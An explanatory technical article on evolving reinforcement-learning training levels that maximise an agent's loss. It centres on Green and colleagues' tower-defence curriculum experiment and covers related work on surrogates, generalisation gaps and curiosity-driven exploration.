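# Evolving training environments that maximise an agent's loss

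## Training an agent across a space of environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, collecting rewards from an environment that is usually a simulation. A program trained in one fixed environment tends to learn little that applies to others, so researchers train it on many environments, usually generated at random. In *Evolutionarily-Curated Curriculum Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Green, Sergent and colleagues proposed replacing the random generator with an evolutionary algorithm that breeds environments where the program's training error, or loss, is high.

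### The agent and its predictions

A simple example of an environment is a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell is either wall or open floor, with one open cell as the start and another as the goal. The agent is the program that moves through the maze. At each step it observes part of its surroundings, perhaps only the nearest cells, and moves up, down, left or right. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. In the systems discussed here, a neural network implements the policy, and the agent learns by changing the network's weights. After every action the agent receives a numerical reward, which is 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for any other move.

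The agent's objective is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in one episode (one attempt at the maze). Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes the return from time t as

R_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal on the first move earns a return of 1, and reaching it on the fifth earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Shorter routes therefore score higher, even though the reward for arriving is always the same.

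The value function V gives the return to expect from each state if the agent carries on with its current policy. The agent does not know these values and has to learn to predict them. It could wait for the end of each episode and compare its predictions with the return it actually got. Temporal-difference learning makes a correction after every single move instead, by comparing the old prediction with a slightly better informed one:

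δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, r is the reward for the move, and δ is the temporal-difference error. The update adds a fraction α of this error to the old prediction, so V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ. The textbook section *Temporal Differences* derives the same rule from a rolling average, where each new number moves the average part of the way towards that number.

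Suppose the agent stands at a corner and predicts a return of 0.8, because corridors like this one have usually led to the goal. It steps round the corner into a dead end, where it predicts a return of 0.3. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.53. With α = 0.1, the prediction for the corner drops from 0.8 to 0.747. In a corridor that the agent has already learned, it might predict 0.72 at one step and 0.8 at the next. The error is then 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.72 = 0, so the prediction of 0.72 doesn't change.

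Training a neural network adjusts its weights to reduce the loss, rather than correcting the cells of a table one at a time. In value-based methods, the loss is the squared temporal-difference error or a close variant, which is about 0.28 at the dead end and 0 in the familiar corridor. All states share the same weights, so a correction at one corner also changes the predictions at corners that look similar. This can enable an agent to handle mazes it has never entered, but it can also cause the agent to generalise wrongly from the mazes it has.

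Value-based agents typically predict a return for each action and take the action with the highest prediction. Other algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train the policy directly and also learn a value function to evaluate its actions. Both approaches produce temporal-difference errors.

### Levels and the distributions they come from

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from a simulator with free parameters, which are settings that the developer leaves open. In a maze, these are the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. Fixing all of them produces one level, and the level space is the set of all levels that the simulator can produce. Even a small maze has a large level space. If each of 100 cells can be wall or floor, there are 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, roughly 10³⁰,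 before counting the possible positions of the start and the goal.

Most of the level space is of no interest. Many layouts wall off the goal, and many others look nothing like a maze anybody would build. The target distribution describes the levels on which the developers want the agent to do well and how often each one appears. The blog post *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference between the two with an agent looking for the way out of a cave. In the target distribution, vegetation tends to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside, but the simulator can just as easily put lava beside the exit. An agent that trains on enough such levels may learn to search in the wrong direction, even though the levels are all valid.

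The standard way to choose training levels is domain randomisation, which samples them from a fixed distribution, often a uniform one over the free parameters. It takes little compute, but it ignores what the agent has learned. Dennis and colleagues also point out that it rarely produces structure. If each cell becomes a wall with probability one half, a given line of ten cells forms an unbroken wall in only one level out of 1,024. Uniform sampling mostly yields scattered blocks, and an agent trained on them may do badly in a maze.

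### The generalisation gap

To check whether an agent has learned a skill or only memorised its training levels, researchers usually measure the generalisation gap, which is the agent's return on training levels minus its return on held-out levels from the same distribution. An agent that has memorised a training maze can recognise it from the walls around the start and replay the route that worked before, but this does not help it in a maze it has not seen.

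Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels it takes to make the gap disappear. One of their test environments consisted of random square mazes, 3 to 25 cells on a side. The agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and had 500 steps to reach the goal. They trained separate agents on sets of different sizes, for 256 million steps each, and published these results in December 2018:

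| Training mazes | Solved in training (%) | Solved when unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

Agents needed around 100,000 levels for these mazes, but the number varies between environments. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with algorithmically generated levels, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels. In MiniGrid, a family of simple grid tasks, 1,000 were enough according to *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), which attributes the difference from Procgen to how much the levels vary. Variety can't be the only factor, since the random mazes look simpler than Procgen's games but needed roughly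 ten times as many levels. The 2018 paper suggests memory as one difficulty, because an agent with a nine-by-nine view has to remember where it has already been.

A similar pattern appears in language-model agents, although the experiment is not directly comparable. *Agent-World* (2026) varied the number of tool-use environments in training from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four benchmark domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score rose more slowly after 500 environments.

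A small gap can also mean that the agent has learned nothing and does equally badly on training and held-out levels. The Procgen paper notes this for some of its games. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compares the training and held-out returns with a floor, the return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels. In the Procgen game heist, agents scored 2.88 on held-out levels after 8 million training steps, and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Training for 25 million steps widened the gap by raising the return on training levels to 6.94, well above the floor of 3.54 there, while the held-out return did not change.

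### What random sampling misses

An agent that scores well above the floor and has a gap of zero may still fail on every level of some rare kind. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also trained agents on an unlimited supply of mazes, with a new one in each episode, and these agents solved 99.4% of unseen mazes. That average doesn't show whether the failures, about six in every 1,000 mazes, are scattered by chance or include every maze with some particular feature.

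Suppose that in one level in 1,000 the agent must start by walking away from the goal to get round a long wall, while heading towards the goal works in all the others. An agent that never learns this still solves 99.9% of levels. Green and colleagues trained one agent on random maps of a tower-defence game, and it reached its best score after 1,600 maps. A random training set of that size would contain 1.6 of the special levels on average. There is about a 20% chance (0.999¹⁶⁰⁰) that it would contain none, and a 32% chance that it would contain exactly one, which would give the agent little to learn from.

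More sampling does help. If special cases occur once in 1,000 levels, about 3,000 levels give a 95% chance of at least one. A fast simulator can generate far more. In another of the 2018 experiments, on a platform game called CoinRun, the agent with unlimited levels encountered about two million different ones, which at the same rate would include 2,000 special cases. But the number of levels needed grows in proportion to the rarity, so a case that occurs once in 100,000 levels needs about 300,000 levels for the same 95% chance. Special cases also remain the same tiny share of the training data however long the sampling continues. Dennis and colleagues point out that domain randomisation produces a policy that does well on average across parameter settings, which does not guarantee good performance on a specific, challenging one.

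If random sampling seldom produces the levels that matter, the obvious alternative is to search for them.

### Evolving levels

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. *The Basics*, a chapter of a neuroevolution textbook, describes the common ingredients, which for mazes are as follows.

1. The algorithm starts with a population, say 50 random mazes, each stored as a grid of wall and floor cells.
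2. It gives each maze a fitness, a number that measures how well the maze serves the purpose of the search. This could be the agent's loss on the maze, or its regret, meaning how far its return falls short of the best achievable one.
3. Selection favours the fitter mazes as parents. One common scheme draws a few mazes at random and picks the fittest of them.
4. Variation turns parents into new mazes. Crossover copies a block of cells from one parent into another, and mutation makes a small random change, such as turning one wall cell into floor. The new mazes replace some or all of the old ones.

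The algorithm then repeats from the second step until the fitness is high enough or the computing budget runs out. It doesn't require information about why a maze scores well or which changes would improve it. This suits mazes because each cell is either wall or floor, so there is no gradient to follow.

Selection speeds up the search when partial progress raises the fitness. If each cell of the ten-by-ten grid is a wall half the time, random sampling produces a particular wall of twenty cells about once in a million levels. A search with selection could instead start from a maze that has ten of the twenty cells in place, flip one random cell of the grid at a time, and keep each change unless it lowers the fitness. If every additional cell of the wall raises the fitness, this search completes the wall in about 290 flips on average. But if the fitness stays flat until the last cell is in place,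 the search wanders at random.

Green and colleagues evolve only the maps. They keep the agent's architecture fixed and update its weights through ordinary training on the maps it plays. This differs from neuroevolution, in which the algorithm evolves the neural network's weights or architecture.

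## The evolutionary generator and its first test

Green and colleagues call their method evolutionarily-curated curriculum learning. In machine learning, a curriculum is a deliberate choice of training examples and their order, and most curricula run from easy to hard. Green and colleagues instead train the agent next on the maps with the highest predicted loss. If high loss indicates something the agent has not learned, this will concentrate training on the agent's weaknesses.

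### The game and the training loop

They tested the method on Attackers and Defenders, a tower-defence game they wrote for the purpose. Attackers appear at source tiles on a grid and walk towards a home tile. Each turn the player places one object on the board: a defender, which damages every attacker within range; a slow tile, which takes attackers two turns to cross; or a block, which they cannot enter. Attackers generally gain hit points as the game goes on, and the game ends when one of them reaches home. The score is the number of attackers killed by then. A level is a starting board, or map.

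The agent is a Q-network, a value-based network that predicts a return for every possible placement on the current board. After a move a on board s that earns reward r and leads to board s′, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γQ′(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)

where a* is the placement that the current network Q rates highest on the new board, and Q′ is an older copy of the network that supplies the value of that placement. A single network in both roles tends to overestimate returns, because it takes the highest of many noisy predictions at face value. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

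Training then repeats five steps.

1. The agent plays five maps.
2. Each move goes into a replay bank as one experience, consisting of the board before the move, the move, the reward and the board after it. The bank holds 20,000 experiences.
3. The Q-network trains on 250 batches of 32 experiences from the bank, and the new loss on each experience sets its priority for later sampling.
4. A separate loss network trains to predict these losses. Its input is the board before the move, and its target is the loss on that experience.
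5. The generator evolves new maps with a high predicted loss.

The third step uses prioritised replay, which draws experiences with a large error more often than others. The probability of drawing an experience is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.6, so four times the priority means 2.3 times as many draws. To limit the resulting bias, the algorithm shrinks the weight updates from frequently drawn experiences. This correction is partial at first and full after 1,000 games. Prioritised replay already steers training towards high loss among situations the agent has met, and the generator extends this to maps the agent has never played.

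### Feasible and infeasible boards

The generator stores each board as a two-dimensional array of tile types. Crossover works on rectangular sub-arrays, and mutation may change several tiles on the same board. Either operation can ruin a playable map, for example by deleting the only route from a source to the home tile. Green and colleagues therefore impose four constraints:

- The home tile lies near the centre of the board.
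- No block lies near the home tile.
- The sources lie in different quadrants of the board.
- Every source has a path to the home tile at the start of the game.

The two constraints on the home tile each score 0 or 1. The two on the sources each score the proportion of sources that comply. A board is feasible if the four scores average exactly 1.

The simplest way to handle an infeasible board is to discard it. Liu and David (2026) do roughly this in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, where a genetic algorithm for grid worlds undoes any mutation that violates a constraint. Another common method is to keep infeasible candidates but subtract a penalty from their fitness. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008) point out in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* that nobody knows how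 to set the size of the penalty from first principles. A very high penalty amounts to discarding the candidate, while a very low one lets high-scoring infeasible candidates fill the population.

The generator in Attackers and Defenders keeps two populations of boards, one feasible and one infeasible. It selects feasible boards only for high predicted loss, and infeasible boards only for how nearly they satisfy the constraints. Each population breeds separately, but feasible parents can have infeasible offspring and vice versa, so the algorithm checks every offspring and places it in the population where it belongs.

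Kimbrough and colleagues argue that the infeasible population helps most when the best solutions lie close to the boundary of what the constraints allow. Selection pushes infeasible candidates towards that boundary, and some of their offspring land just inside it. In a test problem from process design, the infeasible population kept producing feasible offspring throughout the run, at about half the rate at which the feasible population produced infeasible ones. In an earlier application to a financial product, the algorithm found its first feasible solution only after more than 2,500 generations. On a tower-defence board, the boundary includes maps where only one gap connects a source to the home tile. A search that discards infeasible boards can still reach such maps, but not through intermediate boards where a source is sealed off.

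### One generation on a small board

The following example uses a five-by-five board and invented losses. S is a source, H is home, # is a block, ~ is a slow tile and a dot is an empty tile. Attackers move up, down, left or right. "Near home" means the eight tiles around H.

```
    A            B            C            D            E
S # . . .    S . . . .    S # . . .    S # . . .    S ~ . . .
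. . . . .    # . . . .    ~ . . . .    # . . . .    # . . . .
. . H . .    . . H . .    . . H . .    . . H . .    . . H . .
. . . . .    . . . . #    . . . . #    . . . . .    . . . . .
. . . . S    . . . . S    . . . . S    . . . . S    . . . . S
```

The feasible population starts with boards A and B, whose predicted losses are 9.0 and 11.0. Crossover copies the two-by-two area in the bottom right corner of B into A, which adds a block above the lower source. Mutation then turns the tile below the upper source into a slow tile, producing board C. C satisfies all four constraints, so it joins the feasible population, and the loss network predicts a loss of 12.5 for it.

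A second crossover copies rows two and three of B's first two columns into A, producing board D. D has blocks on both sides of the upper source, and attackers can't leave it. Only one of the two sources has a path home, so the path constraint scores 0.5 and the average over the four constraints is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. D goes into the infeasible population, where its high score makes it a strong candidate to breed, regardless of its predicted loss.

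When D breeds, a random mutation has an 8% chance (2 tiles out of 25) of hitting one of the two blocks that seal the source. Suppose it turns the block in the top row into a slow tile. The new board, E, is feasible and has a predicted loss of 13.4. If the feasible population has room for only two boards, E and C stay, and A and B are removed. The average predicted loss rises from 10.0 to 12.95 in one generation. After several generations, the generator gives the agent the fittest feasible board.

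### Predicted and measured loss

When Green and colleagues introduce the method, they write that the generator works "by querying the loss directly". As they describe the experiment, however, a map's fitness is the output of the loss network, which predicts a loss from a board without the agent playing on it. The search therefore optimises a surrogate, a learned model that takes less computation than the measurement it replaces.

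The surrogate greatly reduces the number of games that must be played. With 50 boards and ten generations, for example, measuring every loss would take about 500 games to produce one training map. But the prediction doesn't cover the whole game. The loss network learns from single moves, and an unplayed map has only its opening board, so the fitness is presumably the expected loss on the agent's first placement. That may not resemble the loss in the middle of the game, when the board is full of defenders.

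Searching on predicted loss also favours boards whose loss the network overestimates. Suppose that 500 candidate boards all have a true loss of 10, and that the loss network's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the 500 predictions will be about 16 on average, so the generator would select a board that seems harder than the others but is not. This problem is familiar in evolutionary optimisation. *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (2021) defines a false optimum as an optimum of the approximation that is not an optimum of the original fitness function, and notes that surrogates often mislead the search towards such points. The usual precaution is to measure the true fitness of some candidates during the search, which *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation* (2013) describes as extremely important for reliable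 performance.

The tower-defence generator has a delayed version of this check. The agent plays the selected maps, the Q-network trains on them, and the measured losses then become training data for the loss network. This corrects the loss network when it overestimates a map's loss, but only after that map has taken a place in the curriculum. Errors are probably largest at the start, when the loss network has trained on 50 random maps and the search selects maps that look different from them.

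An inaccurate surrogate isn't always harmful. *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* (2025) mentions that errors can help a search escape local optima. The agent may also learn something from a wrongly selected map, since the map is still valid. But a bad surrogate lets the curriculum drift away from high loss, and no one will notice unless they compare predicted losses with measured ones. Green and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

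### The tower-defence experiment

Three networks started training from scratch on the same 50 random maps, which gave the loss network enough data to make its first predictions. After that, one network continued on random maps, one trained only on evolved maps, and one received equal shares of both. The random maps came from a generator that draws tiles at random and rejects any board that violates the four constraints, so evolved and random maps obeyed the same rules.

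After every 200 training maps, each network played a fixed set of 1,000 random maps. Each score below is the average number of attackers killed per map, and the early losses are the starting values of the training curves.

| Schedule after the first 50 maps | Early loss | Peak score | Training maps at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 12.67 | 20.83 | 1,600 |
| All evolved | 14.44 | 22.14 | 1,600 |
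| Half random, half evolved | 40.95 | 20.22 | 2,000 |

The evolved schedule beat the random one by 1.31 attackers per map, or about 6%. After 400 maps its score was already 21.47, which the random schedule did not reach in 6,800 maps. Comparing peak scores did not put the random network at a disadvantage, because it had 34 tests in which to set its best score.

However, counting training maps leaves out the computation needed to find them. Every evolved map required a search with many passes through the loss network, and Green and colleagues give no computing times. The experiment shows faster learning per map played, which matters most when playing a map takes a lot of computing time.

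The losses are harder to interpret than the scores. The evolved network's early loss was slightly higher than the random network's, which the researchers take as a sign that evolved maps had more to teach. But the two curves soon met and stayed between 7.5 and 9 for a time, before the random network's loss rose gradually to about 10. If the generator kept finding maps with unusually high loss, the evolved network's curve should have stayed above the random network's. Perhaps the agent learned to handle whatever the generator produced, or perhaps the loss network stopped identifying high-loss maps. The curves can't settle the matter because they come from two different networks, but measuring one network's loss on both kinds of map would.

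### The mixed schedule

The mixed schedule's poor result surprised Green and colleagues, who had expected any number of evolved maps to help. It is also odd because half of the mixed network's training maps came from the same distribution as the test maps, while the evolved network trained on only 50 such maps and scored almost two points higher.

Their explanation is that the mixed network learned to tell evolved maps from random ones and developed a separate strategy for each, so what it learned on evolved maps did not carry over to the random maps in the test. Training did not push the evolved network to make this distinction, so it applied everything it had learned to all maps. They say that inspecting the network supports this explanation, but do not describe the inspection.

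The early loss of 40.95 does not fit this account well. They recorded the loss every five maps, so the first ten recordings would fall within the 50 maps that all three networks shared. If 40.95 is the first recording, no evolved map had yet appeared, and the cause must lie in the network's random starting weights or its exploratory moves. If the curve instead starts after the shared maps, a mixture of evolved and random maps should have produced a loss near 12.67 and 14.44, rather than about three times as high. Either way, the network had not had time to develop two strategies. Its loss later fell to between 10 and 14, still above the other two networks' losses. Two conflicting strategies could explain that, but so could a training run that started badly and never fully recovered.

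The cause may also be technical. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales signals by their average and spread across a batch of examples. This causes a problem when a batch mixes ordinary images with images altered to fool the network, because the two kinds have different statistics. *AdvProp*, a training method in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), normalises each kind separately so that the network can learn from both. The Q-network in the tower-defence experiment contains ten residual blocks, which usually include batch normalisation. If they did here, mixed batches could have hurt learning even without any difference in strategy.

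Random maps might also be worse training material. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) modified Prioritized Level Replay, an algorithm that alternates between new random levels and a buffer of high-scoring levels from earlier in training. In their version, the agent still played the random levels to find out which belonged in the buffer, but did not update its weights on them. Over ten runs per method, the modified version did better in unfamiliar mazes after the same number of weight updates. It also did better on 20 simulated Formula One tracks, with half as many updates. Their level scores estimated regret rather than loss, but the result shows that training on random levels as well as selected ones can hurt performance.

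This could explain why the mixed network scored below the evolved one, but not why it scored below the random one, since a diluted curriculum should score between the two pure ones. The gap between the mixed and random networks is only 0.61 points, less than half the gap between the evolved and random ones, and may well be due to chance.

Green and colleagues tested only on random maps. Testing the mixed network on fresh evolved maps as well could separate these explanations. If it had learned two strategies, it should do well on the evolved maps and badly on the random ones. If its starting weights or unsuitable normalisation had damaged it, it would probably do badly on both.

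They propose two remedies, both of which change the generator's fitness. One adds a discriminator, a network that classifies maps as evolved or random, so that the generator can favour maps that pass for random. The other favours maps that differ from those evolved before, which should leave the agent without a common feature to recognise. The discriminator could also identify maps as evolved because their layouts are rare, so a strong penalty for looking evolved would remove some of the edge cases that the generator is meant to find.

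### Rare maps and repeated runs

Green and colleagues justify the method by pointing to edge cases, such as a map where an uncommon move is best. But their test score is an average over random maps, which hides failures in such cases, as the average success rate in mazes does. If an agent killed nobody on a type of map that occurs once in 1,000, its average score would fall by only about 0.02 points.

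If the 1.31 increase in the average came only from maps that occur once in 1,000, the evolved network would have to kill about 1,310 more attackers on each of them, when a typical score is about 21. For maps that occur once in 100, the figure would still be 131. The improvement must therefore come mostly from ordinary maps. This makes the method look better as a way of speeding up training in general, but it does not show whether the agent learned any rare case that random sampling had missed. Testing that would require a separate set of unusual maps, or at least the distribution of scores across the 1,000 maps.

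The comparison also lacks a control for crossover and mutation, which change what maps look like even when selection is unrelated to loss. A fourth schedule could have used the same two-population algorithm with random numbers as fitness. If it had also scored 22, the loss network would not explain the result.

Green and colleagues report one curve per schedule, with no repeated runs and no error bars. Deep reinforcement learning is unusually sensitive to the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a single lucky seed is not evidence. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts that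 the two averages could look like the results of different algorithms.

The scores in the tower-defence paper appear to fluctuate during training. Training was supposed to continue until a network failed to improve in two consecutive tests. The random network peaked at 1,600 maps but kept training until 6,800, so "improve" can't have meant beating the best score so far. If it meant beating the previous test, the random network's score must have kept rising and falling for 5,200 maps without exceeding its peak. A difference of 1.31 points may be larger than these swings, but repeated runs would be needed to tell how often a second random network would have closed the gap.

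### Later experiments

No one appears to have replicated the tower-defence experiment, and the paper has had little visible influence on later work. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), a survey of the field, does not cite it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum* (Song and Schneider, 2022), which reports the most similar later experiment, does not cite it either.

The genetic algorithm evolves scenarios in which the agent fails, such as obstacle courses for a two-legged walker or engine faults for a lunar lander. Fitness depends only on whether the agent fails, but the algorithm favours parents with short descriptions so that offspring keep the parts of a scenario that cause the failure. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm freezes the policy and runs it on every candidate, so it needs no surrogate. The agent then trains on the failures the search has collected.

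Each experiment used ten seeds, or three for the walker because each run took one to two weeks, and measured failure rates on random test scenarios. The lander failed in 5.19% of scenarios after ordinary training and 0.64% after training with the genetic curriculum, but its average reward rose only from 265 to 273. In a version of the walker task with motor faults, failures fell from 3.62% to 2.16% while the average reward stayed at about 300. An average score, like the one in the tower-defence experiment, would have shown little of this improvement.

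Song and Schneider also removed parts of their algorithm to see which mattered. The table gives the results for the walker on random obstacle courses. Genetic distance is the average number of values that must change to turn one training scenario into the next.

| Training scenarios | Failure rate (%) | Genetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.20 | 22.65 |
| Full genetic curriculum | 3.96 | 10.60 |
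| Without mutation | 8.51 | 10.44 |
| Without crossover | 17.63 | 20.92 |
| Random failures | 24.50 | 23.34 |
| A single failure | 33.33 | 0 |

The "random failures" row matters most for the tower-defence result. Here the agent trained on scenarios it could not solve, as in the full algorithm, but they came from random sampling instead of breeding. It failed more than twice as often as an agent with ordinary training, so training on unsolved scenarios alone did harm. Song and Schneider attribute the difference from the full algorithm to crossover, which produces similar scenarios that share parts, so a skill learned in one is useful in the next. Too much similarity is also bad, as the curriculum with a single failure shows. This comparison has three seeds and no error bars, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the gap between 3.96% and 24.50% is large.

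Evolved tower-defence maps share parts for the same reason. The shared parts may have helped the evolved network as much as the maps' loss did. The proposal to reward maps for differing from their predecessors therefore calls for caution, because a strong reward could break up the groups of related maps that make new skills easier to learn.

Other researchers have kept the evolutionary search but changed what evolves or how they score it. Jiwatode, Schlecht and Dockhorn's *Online Optimization of Curriculum Learning Schedules using Evolutionary Optimization* (2024) evolves the order of preset grid-world levels. It trains a copy of the agent on each candidate sequence, then scores the sequence by that copy's average return across all levels. This directly measures whether the training helped, but requires extra training for every candidate. Liu and David select sets of grid worlds for diversity.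 *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that work in a computer's command line, building progressively harder environments from earlier ones. On two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, this method outperformed training in which environments and agent evolve together. The best-known evolutionary level generator, ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), scores levels by estimated regret.

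Loss remained in use mainly in Prioritized Level Replay, which originally ranked levels by the average size of the agent's value errors. The algorithm selects among randomly generated levels and does not evolve new ones. In a revised version, Jiang and colleagues replaced the value-error score with estimates of regret, because they found that value loss can favour policies with highly variable returns.

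## When high loss marks an unlearned case, and when it does not

Green and colleagues write that an agent trained on loss-maximising levels is "necessarily seeing a valid map" to which it has failed to generalise. That inference has four premises:

1. The level is valid.
2. The agent's loss on it is high.
3. High loss on a valid level means that the agent has not learned what the level requires.
4. Training on the level will teach it.

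Each premise usually holds but sometimes fails. Occasional failures would matter little if environments were sampled at random. But a search moves towards whatever raises the loss, and cases where a premise fails can raise it more than real gaps in the agent's skill.

### Four levels compared

Suppose success on a level is worth 1 and failure 0, and compare the agent's prediction at the start with the outcome. If the agent predicts v and succeeds with probability p, its expected squared error is

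p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (v − p)² measures how far the prediction v is from the agent's real success rate p. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome, which remains even when the prediction is exactly right.

Level A requires a trick that the agent hasn't learned. The level looks ordinary, so the agent predicts a 0.9 chance of success, but it succeeds only one time in five. Level B is a coin flip that no policy can influence, and the agent correctly predicts 0.5. Level C is unsolvable but resembles solvable levels, so the agent predicts 0.9 there too. Level D is solvable, but the agent always fails and expects to fail.

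| Level | Predicted value | Success rate | Best possible success rate | Loss | Loss once the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unlearned trick | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| B: coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C: unsolvable | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| D: expected failure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C has the highest loss, although no behaviour would help there, and D, the worst real failure, has a loss of zero. The last column shows the loss if training corrects the agent's predictions but leaves its behaviour unchanged. The loss on A then drops by three quarters, although the agent still fails four times out of five, and the coin flip has the highest loss.

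Loss measures how badly an agent predicts, so it can be high even when the agent performs well. An agent that always solved a level but predicted 0.2 would have a loss of 0.64, almost the same as on A, even though it had nothing to learn about how to act. A and D differ from the other two levels in the gap between the actual and the best possible success rate, but the loss formula doesn't include the best possible rate.

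Value-based agents choose actions using their predictions, so wrong predictions and wrong actions tend to occur together. If such an agent overrates its usual action on a level, correcting that prediction may lead it to choose the right action instead. But an error that shifts the predictions for all actions equally doesn't change the agent's choice. And in PPO, the value function only helps to train the policy, so the policy can be right while the value function is wrong.

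### Valid levels that nobody can solve

A generator's constraints may not rule out levels like C. In the tower-defence game, they guarantee that attackers can reach the home tile, but not that a good player can hold them off for long. On a map with very short routes, even perfect play might kill only a few attackers. If the agent predicts a typical score there, its loss will be high.

Unsolvable cases are easy to detect in some simulators. A program needs to visit at most 100 cells to check whether a ten-by-ten maze can be solved. No such check exists for a two-legged walker on rough terrain. If any agent crosses a terrain, that proves it is passable, but no number of failures proves that it is impassable.

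*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) warns of the same problem in a score built on learned values, where overestimates may give unsolvable levels high scores. It adds that two widely used scores avoid unsolvable levels only because they are biased towards levels the agent usually solves. A score with that bias would tend to miss A as well.

If the agent can recognise unsolvable levels, training on C teaches it to predict 0 and the high loss disappears. But an agent that sees only the nearest cells can't tell from the start of a maze whether a wall surrounds the goal. It will keep overestimating new unsolvable mazes, and the generator can keep supplying them.

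### What goes into the number

One episode is a poor measure of a level's loss. Suppose the agent solves certain levels 90% of the time and correctly predicts a 0.9 chance of success. Its expected loss is only 0.09, but each failed attempt gives a loss of 0.81. If it plays 100 such levels once each, about ten of them will appear worse than A does on average. Samvelyan notes that misestimated scores can lead a generator to overemphasise tasks where the agent does badly through randomness, or to overlook informative ones. Replaying the highest-scoring levels removes most of these false alarms and also exposes levels that rank highly only because a surrogate overestimates their loss.

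The loss also depends on the size of the rewards. It is a squared error, so multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the loss by 100. A coin flip for a prize of 10 has a loss of 25, nearly 40 times that of A. In a game with a reward of 1 per kill, an error of 10% on a return of 40 gives a loss of 16, while predicting 0 for a return of 3 gives only 9. A search on raw loss will therefore favour levels with large returns. Dividing each error by the typical return on that level would help. The problem hardly arises in mazes where the reward for success is always 1.

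Averaging over moves can also hide a failure. If an agent predicts 0.9 throughout a 20-move episode and then fails, each prediction agrees with the next until the last move. Without discounting, 19 errors are therefore zero and the average loss is 0.04. Prioritized Level Replay, which ranks levels by value error, largely avoids this. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) explains that the method's score for each move includes the discounted errors of all later moves, so a surprise at the end also counts in the scores of earlier moves.

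### The noisy television

The coin flip is an old problem in curiosity-driven exploration, where an agent earns extra reward for reaching situations it predicts badly. Jiang points out that choosing levels by their learning potential is a similar search, but over environments instead of states.

Predictions can be bad because the agent lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), which more data can fix, or because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty), which remains however much data the agent has. The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty is a television showing static. An agent rewarded for prediction error can watch it forever, because it can never predict the next picture. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television to a maze, with channels that changed at random when the agent took an action. Learning slowed drastically, although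 some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward, and later that year he proposed rewarding the reduction in error, or learning progress, which should be close to zero for random noise. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several such rewards on a 30 by 30 grid whose cells each displayed 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's pattern never changed, and in the other half it was new and random on every visit. The table shows the prediction error of the agent's model on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

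| Reward for exploring | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error minus a learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

A model that had learned nothing and predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agent that pursued raw prediction error therefore learned essentially nothing about the predictable half, because it spent its time among the random cells.

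The simplest form of learning progress also did worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in a single sample. The measure is also biased, because an update moves the model's prediction towards the pattern it has just seen, so its error on that pattern falls even if the next one will be completely different. Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a second network, a critic, to predict how much error remains after an update, and rewards only the error above that noise floor. For the random cells, the critic came within 5% of the true noise floor after 400 steps, long before the agent had learned the rest of the grid.

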